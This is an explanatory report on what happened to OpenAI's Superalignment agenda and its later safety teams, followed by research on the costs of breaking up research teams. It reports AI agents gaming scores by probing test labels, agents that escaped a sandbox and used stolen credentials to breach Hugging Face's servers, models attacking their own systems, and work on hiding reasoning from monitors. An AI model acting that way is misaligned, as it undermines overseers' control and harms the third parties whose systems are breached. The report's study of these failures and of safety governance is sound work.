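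The best evidence of what happened to robustness and adversarial testing is an OpenAI job posting, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*. It describes a new team that would demonstrate how AI systems could go badly wrong, automate stress tests, and investigate why safety measures fail. This work overlaps closely with the old plan, but the posting names no former Superalignment members and describes intentions rather than results.

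Two OpenAI job postings for groups called Alignment Science suggest that its priorities shifted. In the first, from about June 2024, weeks after the Superalignment team disbanded, OpenAI wanted methods that would still work when AI capabilities "scale beyond human ability to directly supervise them". The 2026 posting, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, emphasized getting models to follow users' intentions and admit their own mistakes. This change fits the shift toward present-day models in the code-review work, but two postings are thin evidence, and other OpenAI teams now cover supervision.

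### OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog

OpenAI launched its Alignment Research Blog on December 1, 2025, with an introduction and two technical posts, including the one on code review. The introduction, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. It describes alignment and safety research as "the shared work of many teams", although OpenAI also has teams dedicated to it. By late 2026, the blog's front page included Pachocki's essay and a post on choosing which data to examine when testing a model's safety.

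Naomi Bashkansky, who had joined OpenAI's Alignment team that January, wrote in *Announcing: OpenAI’s Alignment Research Blog* that she had found "more safety research than I'd expected". She said much of it had nowhere to appear because it was too short or informal for the company's main blog. Bashkansky was promoting the new blog and had not been at OpenAI when the Superalignment team existed, so her remark does not establish whether the company was doing more or less safety research than before. It is still a good reason not to judge OpenAI's effort by its published papers alone.

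Her explanation may also be incomplete. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish about the risks of advanced AI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. A blog for informal posts solves the problem Bashkansky described, but not this chilling effect.

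Readers also argued about the blog's purpose. One objected that the introduction assumed OpenAI would develop self-improving AI, when a safety team should find out whether anyone can do so safely. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the company should not build such a system if it could not be made safe, and the staff added a passage saying so. Another reader argued that the best way to learn whether any approach is safe is to study a particular one as it develops, which Superalignment had also assumed.

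OpenAI has also kept a version of the automated researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Leike wanted his specifically for alignment and had hoped to have mostly built it by about July 2026. OpenAI's system is supposed to advance AI in general and could work on alignment too. The company will have to decide how much of the system's time to spend on alignment, just as it once had to decide how much compute to give Leike's team.

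### The move to Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic in late May 2024, less than two weeks after announcing his resignation. He wrote on X that he would continue the superalignment mission there, with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. This looks more like a transfer of the agenda than anything that happened at OpenAI, since Anthropic now had a leader, a budgeted team and a named set of questions.

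By late August, according to Goldman, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left OpenAI. All three had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, as had Leike and Sutskever, so at least five of its twelve authors were gone. Kirchner later published with Leike at Anthropic. After Leike left, OpenAI had put John Schulman, one of its co-founders, in charge of research on the risks of more powerful models. Schulman also moved to Anthropic that August but stayed only about six months.

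### Nine AI agents and an old problem

In April 2026 Leike and Kirchner's group combined two parts of the old plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by having them work on weak-to-strong generalization. The paper shares two authors with Burns and colleagues' study, cites it and uses its measure, the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Leike had spoken in 2023 of turning compute into alignment, and the new paper similarly describes a system that turns "compute into alignment progress".

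The researchers could not bring OpenAI's models or its private ChatGPT data with them, so they used two small public Qwen models, with the student about eight times the size of its teacher. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10 percent of the gap on the same kind of task with plain training.

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23, or 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then worked on the problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and posting findings to a shared forum. They reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model use.

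Several of the agents' methods looked for information the student already had. One that scored 0.93 searched the student's internal activity, without using any correct answers, for a pattern that might separate true answers from false ones. It then gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the weak teacher. The search technique came from research Burns had done before the weak-to-strong project.

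The agents did better when the researchers gave each a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Without these starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two authors had. Giving the agents a detailed workflow made their results worse.

The gap between the agents and the two authors is smaller than the scores suggest. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test questions. Wen and colleagues admit that the test set had in effect become a validation set, the data used to adjust a method before testing it.

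They therefore tried the two leading methods on mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting the settings for each task but not changing the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the study and gives the results.

| | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | Not given | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

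The 0.47 on coding was still twice the best human-tuned result. The best method evidently learned something more general than the quirks of one dataset, while the second relied on abilities the student had in math but mostly lacked in coding.

The agents also tried to game the score in ways none of the authors had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to find the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Humans were therefore still needed, even on a problem chosen because a computer could score it.

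The trial most relevant to Anthropic's products was disappointing. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's normal training system, and gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective" method in its summary, but according to the full report, it was one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly, and they tried only one idea. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the discoveries help a model of the size companies sell.

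### The study of ten alignment failures

Kirchner and Jiaxin Wen, one of the April study's lead authors, extended the work on the automated researcher in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they and Chen had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users, and obedience to hidden instructions. Leike was not an author this time, but the study cites the article in which he and Sutskever announced Superalignment.

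For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and a perfect result. The researchers combined scores from several tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement.

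On all ten problems, the leading method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

That result is better evidence of the value of repeated trials than of who has better ideas. The human researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues make much the same point and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, mostly agents rerunning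 a method to get a lucky score, and reported none of those attempts as results.

The methods that produced these improvements also made the models worse at following instructions on all ten problems, by about 10 to 12 percentage points on five of them. The headline results don't include these drops. The study's check for lost abilities could reject only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points, so all of these methods passed.

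In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65 percent in an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is the closest anyone has publicly come to Superalignment's central idea of using one AI system to align a more capable successor. But the successor was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on an index of general capability, and the researchers do not know whether the gains would persist after further training.

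Unlike the April trial, this one produced a useful result on a model close to those Anthropic sells. But it avoided the hardest part of the 2023 plan. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public tests, which they explicitly contrast with scalable oversight, where people have trouble telling whether an answer is right. If agents keep improving fastest on problems with a clear score, aligning superintelligence, the problem Superalignment was named for, could be the last one they help with.

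Other Anthropic research covers the remaining parts of the agenda. The *Alignment Science Blog* includes Petri, a public tool that uses AI agents to invent situations in which another model might misbehave, much as the robustness work was meant to do. Chen and colleagues used it for their audits. The blog also describes an attempt to train models to reason about malicious tasks without being caught. Monitoring both the models' reasoning and their answers prevented this, at least in current models. This resembles the adversarial testing Leike described, but again the only visible link is the similar topic.

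### Grants, outside research and Sutskever's company

OpenAI also funded research outside the company, announcing $10 million in grants in December 2023 for academics, nonprofits and individual researchers working on the alignment of superhuman AI. Such grants can support research after the sponsoring team has gone, but it is hard to tell which work they made possible and which the weak-to-strong paper inspired because it was easy to repeat. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) came out the same month OpenAI disbanded the team. A bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, *‘AI safety’ tag*, lists further studies from that year, including one on weak models judging strong ones and another on whether strong models may deceive their weak teachers.

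The same bibliography lists a June 2024 article by Ashlee Vance about Sutskever's plan to continue his work at a new research lab, Safe Superintelligence. The company's aim is much like the old team's, and Sutskever connects the two, but neither fact shows that the company took over any of the team's five lines of research.

### Leaving together and leaving one at a time

OpenAI had lost a group of safety researchers before. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, which had raised $124 million by May 2021. The founders already knew how to work together and could choose their own priorities, so Olah's interpretability research had stable support almost immediately.

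Kokotajlo told Goldman that the 2024 exodus had "not been like a coordinated thing", with people "individually giving up". By his count, about 16 of roughly 30 people stayed, and some of them had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The later papers fit his description, with Trębacz, Gao and Baker still at OpenAI and Leike and Kirchner at Anthropic.

Leaving separately probably did less damage than it would have in 2020, because the earlier group had since built Anthropic, which could hire people who left later. Leike could start work there without first raising money or training a model. Without Anthropic, he might have had to choose between founding a company, as Sutskever did, and working at a university without access to the most capable models.

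### The test that nobody seems to have taken over

The table gives the best-supported continuation of each part of the agenda.

| Part of the agenda | Later work | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Code and action review at OpenAI | Shared author and a citation |
| Generalization | Automated weak-to-strong study at Anthropic | Shared authors, a citation and the same measure |
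| Automated interpretability | Weight-sparse models at OpenAI | Shared authors, but a different approach |
| Robustness | Petri at Anthropic and planned stress tests at OpenAI | Similar topic |
| Adversarial testing | Tests of hidden reasoning at Anthropic and planned demonstrations at OpenAI | Similar topic |
| Automated alignment researcher | Two studies at Anthropic | Shared authors and citations |

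No one has visibly continued Leike's plan to use the team's methods to check one another. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the comparison he proposed, and the people who worked on the methods together in 2023 are now at different teams and companies. OpenAI may have noticed such gaps, since it advertised for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment* to help with important alignment and safety priorities that "don't otherwise have an owner".

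## OpenAI's later reorganizations: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness

After Superalignment, OpenAI broke up two more groups, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In July 2026 it reportedly broke up Preparedness too, though OpenAI denies this. Unlike the other two, Preparedness had a written procedure for the company to follow when a model became too dangerous. OpenAI had to use that procedure about a week after the team was reportedly disbanded.

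| Team | Task | Size | End | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI | Unclear | October 2024, when its leader resigned | Other OpenAI teams, including Mission Alignment |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting and explaining OpenAI's mission | Seven people | February 2026, after 16 months | Spread across the company |
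| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | Unclear | Late July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Subject leads under the head of safety |

### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage's team advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work at least as well as people. In a post explaining his resignation, Brundage wrote that he wanted to publish more freely, be more independent, and work on problems that affect the whole industry. He also thought he had done much of what he came to OpenAI to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial.

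Unlike Jan Leike five months earlier, Brundage did not accuse the company of denying his team resources. But his reasons for leaving don't explain why OpenAI broke up the team. A company that wants to keep a team usually looks for a new leader, but OpenAI divided this one up. Its economic research went to the company's new chief economist, the remaining staff went to several other teams, and Brundage arranged for some projects to move to Mission Alignment. When OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, any of those projects still running lost their team for a second time.

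Brundage continued his policy research outside the company. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He can now criticize OpenAI without its permission, but he can no longer advise its executives from inside, with knowledge of its unreleased models.

### Was Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment?

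Mission Alignment did a different job from Superalignment, although their names are similar and TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it "Superalignment's successor". When Sam Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead mission alignment, he described the role as getting the company and its culture into a position to achieve its mission. After closing the team, OpenAI called it a support function that had helped employees and the public understand that mission.

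The second description would be weak evidence by itself, because a company has an interest in making a team it has just closed sound unimportant. But OpenAI also had technical alignment researchers throughout the period. In February 2025, it described separate "safety and alignment research teams" that studied Superalignment's subject, how to make AI systems "consistently follow human intent" (OpenAI, 2025).

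OpenAI therefore probably lost little alignment research when Mission Alignment ended, but it may have lost a group whose job was to ask whether the company's decisions served its stated purpose. OpenAI moved the members to other work and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He had left by August 2026.

### What happened to Preparedness

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in October 2023 to measure dangerous capabilities and forecast new ones. In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a new head of the team, who would develop threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause severe harm), run tests and set risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 to take the job.

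About five months later, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI shut the team down and reassigned its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which summarizes that report, states that nobody appears to have lost a job and that the company called the change streamlining. A spokesperson then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

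The two accounts agree on how OpenAI has divided the work but disagree on whether the people doing it are still a team. Scandinaro now studies the implications of AI that improves itself, and OpenAI's reply did not name another head of Preparedness, so the group no longer seems to have its own leader. TNW wrote that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain presumably does, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety systems.

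### The Preparedness Framework

The team's most durable product is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three subjects the spokesperson listed. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

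The procedure has five main steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a new model and report the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has reached a threshold or needs closer study.
3. If the model has reached one, staff write a second report on the safeguards and how well they work.
4. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation.
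5. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI could take all five steps without a team called Preparedness, as long as someone ran the tests. The original framework, from December 2023, depended more on the team. It made Preparedness responsible for evaluating models and had the advisory group review the team's work, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

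OpenAI now also has a legal reason to keep the procedure. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it meets California's law on advanced AI and a European code of practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, responsible for complying. It commits the company to a review at least once a year and a public explanation of any major change within 30 days. These duties stay with the company however it rearranges its staff, but the document doesn't say which team must carry them out. It also lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, though two months later it was unclear whether anyone still held that title.

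It is unclear how firmly the framework binds OpenAI. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the 2025 version clearly better than the first, partly because it took seriously the risk of misaligned models being used inside the company. But the new version did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so AI Lab Watch concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and it called the first version "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023).

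A written procedure also preserves tests better than it preserves research. The framework names five further dangers that OpenAI does not yet track with thresholds, including a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, to hide its abilities during tests, and to undermine safeguards. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and measurements for these but gave no deadline, so the research could shrink without anyone breaking a written rule. The spokesperson's reply named research leaders for the three subjects that already have thresholds, but nobody responsible for the other five. People elsewhere in OpenAI may well study them, since its planned misalignment team would work on some of the same problems.

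### The August 2026 test

The danger of long, unsupervised action became concrete in July, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

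The framework faced a direct test the next month with a different model, the upcoming Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, while a White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

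On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. In one assessment, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that, when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

Soon after the reported breakup, OpenAI could evidently still run its tests, recognize a threshold and accept a costly delay. It could also make new tests. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known software flaws but might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a replacement from 20 flaws made public more recently. This suggests that the expertise was still at the company. But a week or a month is too short to reveal the usual damage from losing a team. The people who knew the work were mostly still at OpenAI, and many of the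 tests probably dated from before the reorganization. If the subject leads are worse at anticipating new dangers, that will take years to show.

The Hugging Face attack also makes it hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the framework. OpenAI says it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack to secure its systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows more clearly what the August 7 finding added. OpenAI had already required monitoring for certain training and tests of its strongest models. After the finding, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required the strictest security for all work on the model. The monitoring was substantial, since OpenAI estimated that it used about 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored.

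Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18 the update was still under way, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and some Astra training was continuing under the new controls.

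OpenAI could reply that it only suspected a Critical capability at that point, and that the new controls were the required safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and four days later judged Astra's protections good enough for release. The September announcement described those protections at some length but left many test results for a later document, so outsiders could not yet check OpenAI's judgment. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to slow down and public terms for explaining why, but there is weaker evidence that it forced the company to do anything.

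### Should safety staff work inside research?

The change to Preparedness followed a larger one earlier in July, when Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left OpenAI and the company put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development, with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

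The case for Chen's view is that a safety team can do little about a model it first sees shortly before release. A central team's warnings are also easy to ignore, as TNW points out, because the people writing them are not the people building the system. Astra's results on one OpenAI test provide some support. The test tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems when they got stuck on a task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. A team that only examined finished models could not have produced that improvement. But OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects, most of which must have begun before the merger, so the result is better evidence for working on training than for the new reporting lines.

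Critics say that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. Glaese does have a conflict of interest, because the job now includes both making progress on models and finding reasons to hold them back. Staff who want a delay have to persuade someone whose own work it would slow. But the old arrangement wasn't very independent either. The head of Preparedness worked within Safety Systems, and OpenAI's leaders could reject the advisory group's advice. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public promise of compute, and it still lost its arguments over resources. Google has tried both arrangements since 2024, moving responsible AI staff closer to its model builders and then away again.

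Chen and his critics both predict fewer delayed launches, so a drop in delays would not show which side is right. Chen expects staff to fix problems early enough that few launches need to wait, while his critics expect staff to object less often or to be overruled more often when they do.

A better test would use records of what safety staff asked for, when they asked, and how OpenAI's leaders responded. If Chen is right, staff should raise requests earlier and leaders should accept most of them. His critics would expect staff to make fewer serious requests, leaders to refuse more of them, and more dangers to come to light only after release. Some of these records should already exist, because the framework requires OpenAI to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Simply comparing the periods before and after July 2026 would still mislead,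 because the Hugging Face attack probably made everyone at OpenAI more cautious for a while.

Testing the complaint that nobody has the whole picture requires different evidence. Some dangers involve more than one subject. According to the framework, for example, a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act for long periods could disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. Detailed analysis of such combinations in OpenAI's future risk reports would show that somebody is looking across the subjects, but the critics will have a good case if each report consists of three separate assessments.

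### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

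The three researchers gave different explanations for their firing. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni thought OpenAI had fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

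Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press or going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. Balesni had been talking to people at other companies about commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says senior staff knew about the work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

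Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing which rules OpenAI thinks the researchers broke. The accounts overlap more than they seem to. Wang agrees that she opened the email, so the dispute there is over her intent and how serious it was. According to the letter, "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, so an employee could act in good faith and still do something the company later considered a violation. Balesni's explanation is the hardest to test because it concerns OpenAI's motives.

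It is also too early to say what happened to the three researchers' projects. Korbak's may have been the most immediately useful, because he was trying to find out why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and the monitors that OpenAI added in August read that reasoning. OpenAI has a team working on the subject, so the work probably continues without him. Wang had helped lead a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Someone else can take over such a program if it is well documented.

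Balesni's project looks the most fragile. An agreement among competing companies depends on people who trust one another enough to discuss unreleased models, and a replacement would have to earn that trust. The letter says such an effort needs extensive communication with outsiders, which the remaining staff may now consider risky. Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI included METR among four outside groups that would assess its work from within the company.

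## What larger studies find when research teams break up

Economists have estimated the harm from team breakups, which a single case can't show, by following thousands of inventors who lost teammates when an employer went bankrupt, a colleague died or another company bought the firm. Those who relied on their teammates usually produced less for several years afterward. None of these studies is about safety research, and nearly all measure output in patents.

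Most of them use the same basic calculation:

effect = change in affected inventors' output − change in similar inventors' output.

Suppose inventors who lose their team go from ten patents to seven afterward, while similar inventors who keep their teams go from ten to nine. The estimated effect is a loss of two patents, since one of the three would have disappeared anyway. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the comparison group, so it matters whom each study chose.

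### Inventors at bankrupt companies

In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024) studied US inventors at 588 public and 363 private companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1980 and 2015. They identified each inventor's employer from the company names on the inventor's patents. The main comparison group was inventors whose employers went bankrupt at a different time.

On average, inventors produced about 4 percent fewer patents after the bankruptcy. That drop could partly reflect the failing company's poor technology, so it is more useful to compare inventors at the same company. Baghai and colleagues measured how much each inventor relied on the team by the share of their earlier patents produced with coworkers there. Inventors who had always worked with coworkers suffered a 6 percent larger drop in patents than those who never had, and a 10 percent larger drop in citations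 per patent. Before the bankruptcy, the inventors who worked with others had been more productive, and the two groups' output had moved in parallel. Most of the extra loss faded after about five years.

The teams broke up quickly. In the year of the bankruptcy and the year after, inventors were about 20 percentage points less likely to still have at least three-quarters of their teammates from four years earlier, a relative drop of a third.

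These output figures cover inventors only until their last patent, and many people stopped patenting. About 73 percent were still active a year after the bankruptcy and about half after five years. After two years, inventors who had worked only in teams were 12 percentage points less likely to be active than those who had worked alone, a difference equal to 18 percent of the average survival rate. If 18 percent fewer people each produce 6 percent fewer patents, the group's total falls by about 23 percent. This estimate is rough because the people who quit may have been less productive than those who continued, but a study that followed only those who continued would find just the 6 percent drop.

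Team inventors lost about twice as much when the company was liquidated, but suffered no extra loss when another industrial company bought it.

The study can't completely isolate the effect of broken teams, because neither bankruptcy nor the choice to work in a team is random. Comparing colleagues at the same company rules out many alternative explanations, but Baghai and colleagues acknowledge that team inventors may have had other problems, such as more trouble finding a suitable new employer. Broken teams are still the most plausible cause of the extra loss.

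### Do people do better if they move together?

An earlier draft, *Bankruptcy, Team-specific Human Capital, and Innovation* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2017), tested this directly on a smaller sample of 156 public companies, which employed 3,639 inventors the year before the companies went bankrupt. For each inventor, it calculated the share of former colleagues who moved to the same new employer, giving more weight to those who had often patented with the inventor. When a large share of the team moved together, the inventor's output, measured in citations, rose after the bankruptcy.

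The 2024 version makes the more cautious claim that moving together limits the losses. The caution is justified because companies prefer to hire teams they expect to do well. In the later data, pairs of inventors were much more likely to end up at the same new company if they had done more of their work together or if their joint patents had attracted more citations. Teams that moved together therefore probably succeeded partly because they were better to begin with. A new employer may also have had more money for research than a bankrupt one.

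Some US states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor. Baghai and colleagues found that inventors in states with strong enforcement were less likely to move together than elsewhere, and that team inventors' output fell further. California does not enforce these agreements, which made it easier for Jan Leike and several colleagues to go from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024.

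### What a working partnership is worth

Economists attribute such losses to team-specific skill, the knowledge and habits that make people productive with particular colleagues but are of little use with anyone else. This skill is tacit and belongs to the group. For example, two researchers may know which of them should check the other's statistics, but neither can use that knowledge alone.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, estimated the value of an established collaboration from the deaths of 4,714 US inventors aged 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared about 14,000 co-inventors of those who died with about 13,000 co-inventors of their living matches. Eight years after the deaths, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4 percent less than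 the other group and had 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations.

Inventors at the same company who had never patented with the person who died did not suffer and produced slightly more patents, so disruption at the company can't explain the loss among co-inventors. That loss was larger for people who had worked closely with the dead inventor, and about the same when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company.

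Most of the missing patents were ones the two partners would probably have produced together. The survivors' total patents fell by about 9 percent, but patents without the former partner fell by only about 3 percent. Jaravel and colleagues also found that a partnership became more valuable as the two people gained experience working together. This explanation fits the data better than the idea that some pairs simply suit each other from the start. A company that assembles an equally talented new team should therefore expect it to do worse than the old team for a while.

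Death separates teammates more completely than disbanding does. After a team disbands, former teammates can still answer questions, write papers together or join the same company later, which may be why the losses after bankruptcies were smaller. But a death usually leaves the rest of the team in place, whereas a disbanding can break many partnerships at once.

### Why a company can replace one person

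Companies often cope well with the loss of one researcher. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2026) studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany and about 3,500 people who had patented with them in the previous ten years. It compared these co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar people who had not died. Employment records showed whether each co-inventor worked at the same place as the inventor when the death occurred.

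Over the next eight years, inventors who lost a partner at another workplace produced about 12 percent fewer patents than the comparison group. Those who lost a partner at their own workplace showed no significant change. Their estimate was slightly positive, but the uncertainty around it includes a loss of up to about 5 percent.

Poege and colleagues think employers made up for the internal losses by preserving knowledge and hiring replacements. They could not observe this directly, so they used two other measures. One was how often a workplace's patents built on earlier ones by other people there, a sign that knowledge outlasted the people who produced it. The other was how many of its inventors were new hires. Workplaces that scored low on both saw a significant loss after an internal death, while those that scored high on both saw a gain. Inventors at places that hired heavily also produced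 more patents with new partners after internal deaths, which supports the explanation.

Even at good employers, losing one of the most productive colleagues significantly reduced the remaining researchers' output, but losing one of the least productive increased it, perhaps because the replacement was better.

A company can replace one person because the remaining colleagues know which projects were under way, can judge the candidates, and can teach the new hire what the documents leave out. The company also has a vacancy and a budget, and its managers want the work to continue. When a company disbands the whole team, it usually loses all of these, so the near-zero effect of a single death is weak evidence of how much harm disbanding does. OpenAI has done both, hiring a new head for Preparedness but dividing up AGI Readiness when its leader left.

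Poege and colleagues count people as internal colleagues only if they work at the same establishment, roughly a company's operations in one industry and one town, so some of the "external" partners worked for another part of the same company. About 60 percent of them had once worked at the same place as the survivor. Sharing an employer may do little for two researchers after a company sends them to different divisions. The study doesn't test that, since reassigned colleagues can still call each other, but it is a reason not to assume that retaining a team's staff is enough to preserve its abilities.

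### When another company buys the laboratory

An acquisition resembles a disbanding in that it affects a whole research group at once. After Glaxo bought Wellcome in the mid-1990s, it closed Wellcome's main British research site, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff, and lost more talent than it had expected. *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation*, a 2026 study of the drug industry by Ornaghi and Cassi, uses this example. It tracks inventors through their European patents from 1978 to 2015 and compares those at acquired companies with those at companies that were not acquired.

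| After the acquisition | Change in likelihood | Patents lost per inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor stops patenting | Up 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points | About 2, more than 30% of expected output |
| Inventor moves to another company | Up 12.2 to 18.9 percentage points | About 2, a 30% drop |
| Inventor stays | Not estimated separately | Nearly 1 |

The most productive inventors also became more likely to stop or leave, so the buyers were apparently not just removing the weakest researchers. Among those who stayed, output fell mainly for people who did not work with the buyer's staff, and very little for those who did. This suggests that a new host can preserve much of a group's output if its existing staff work with the newcomers.

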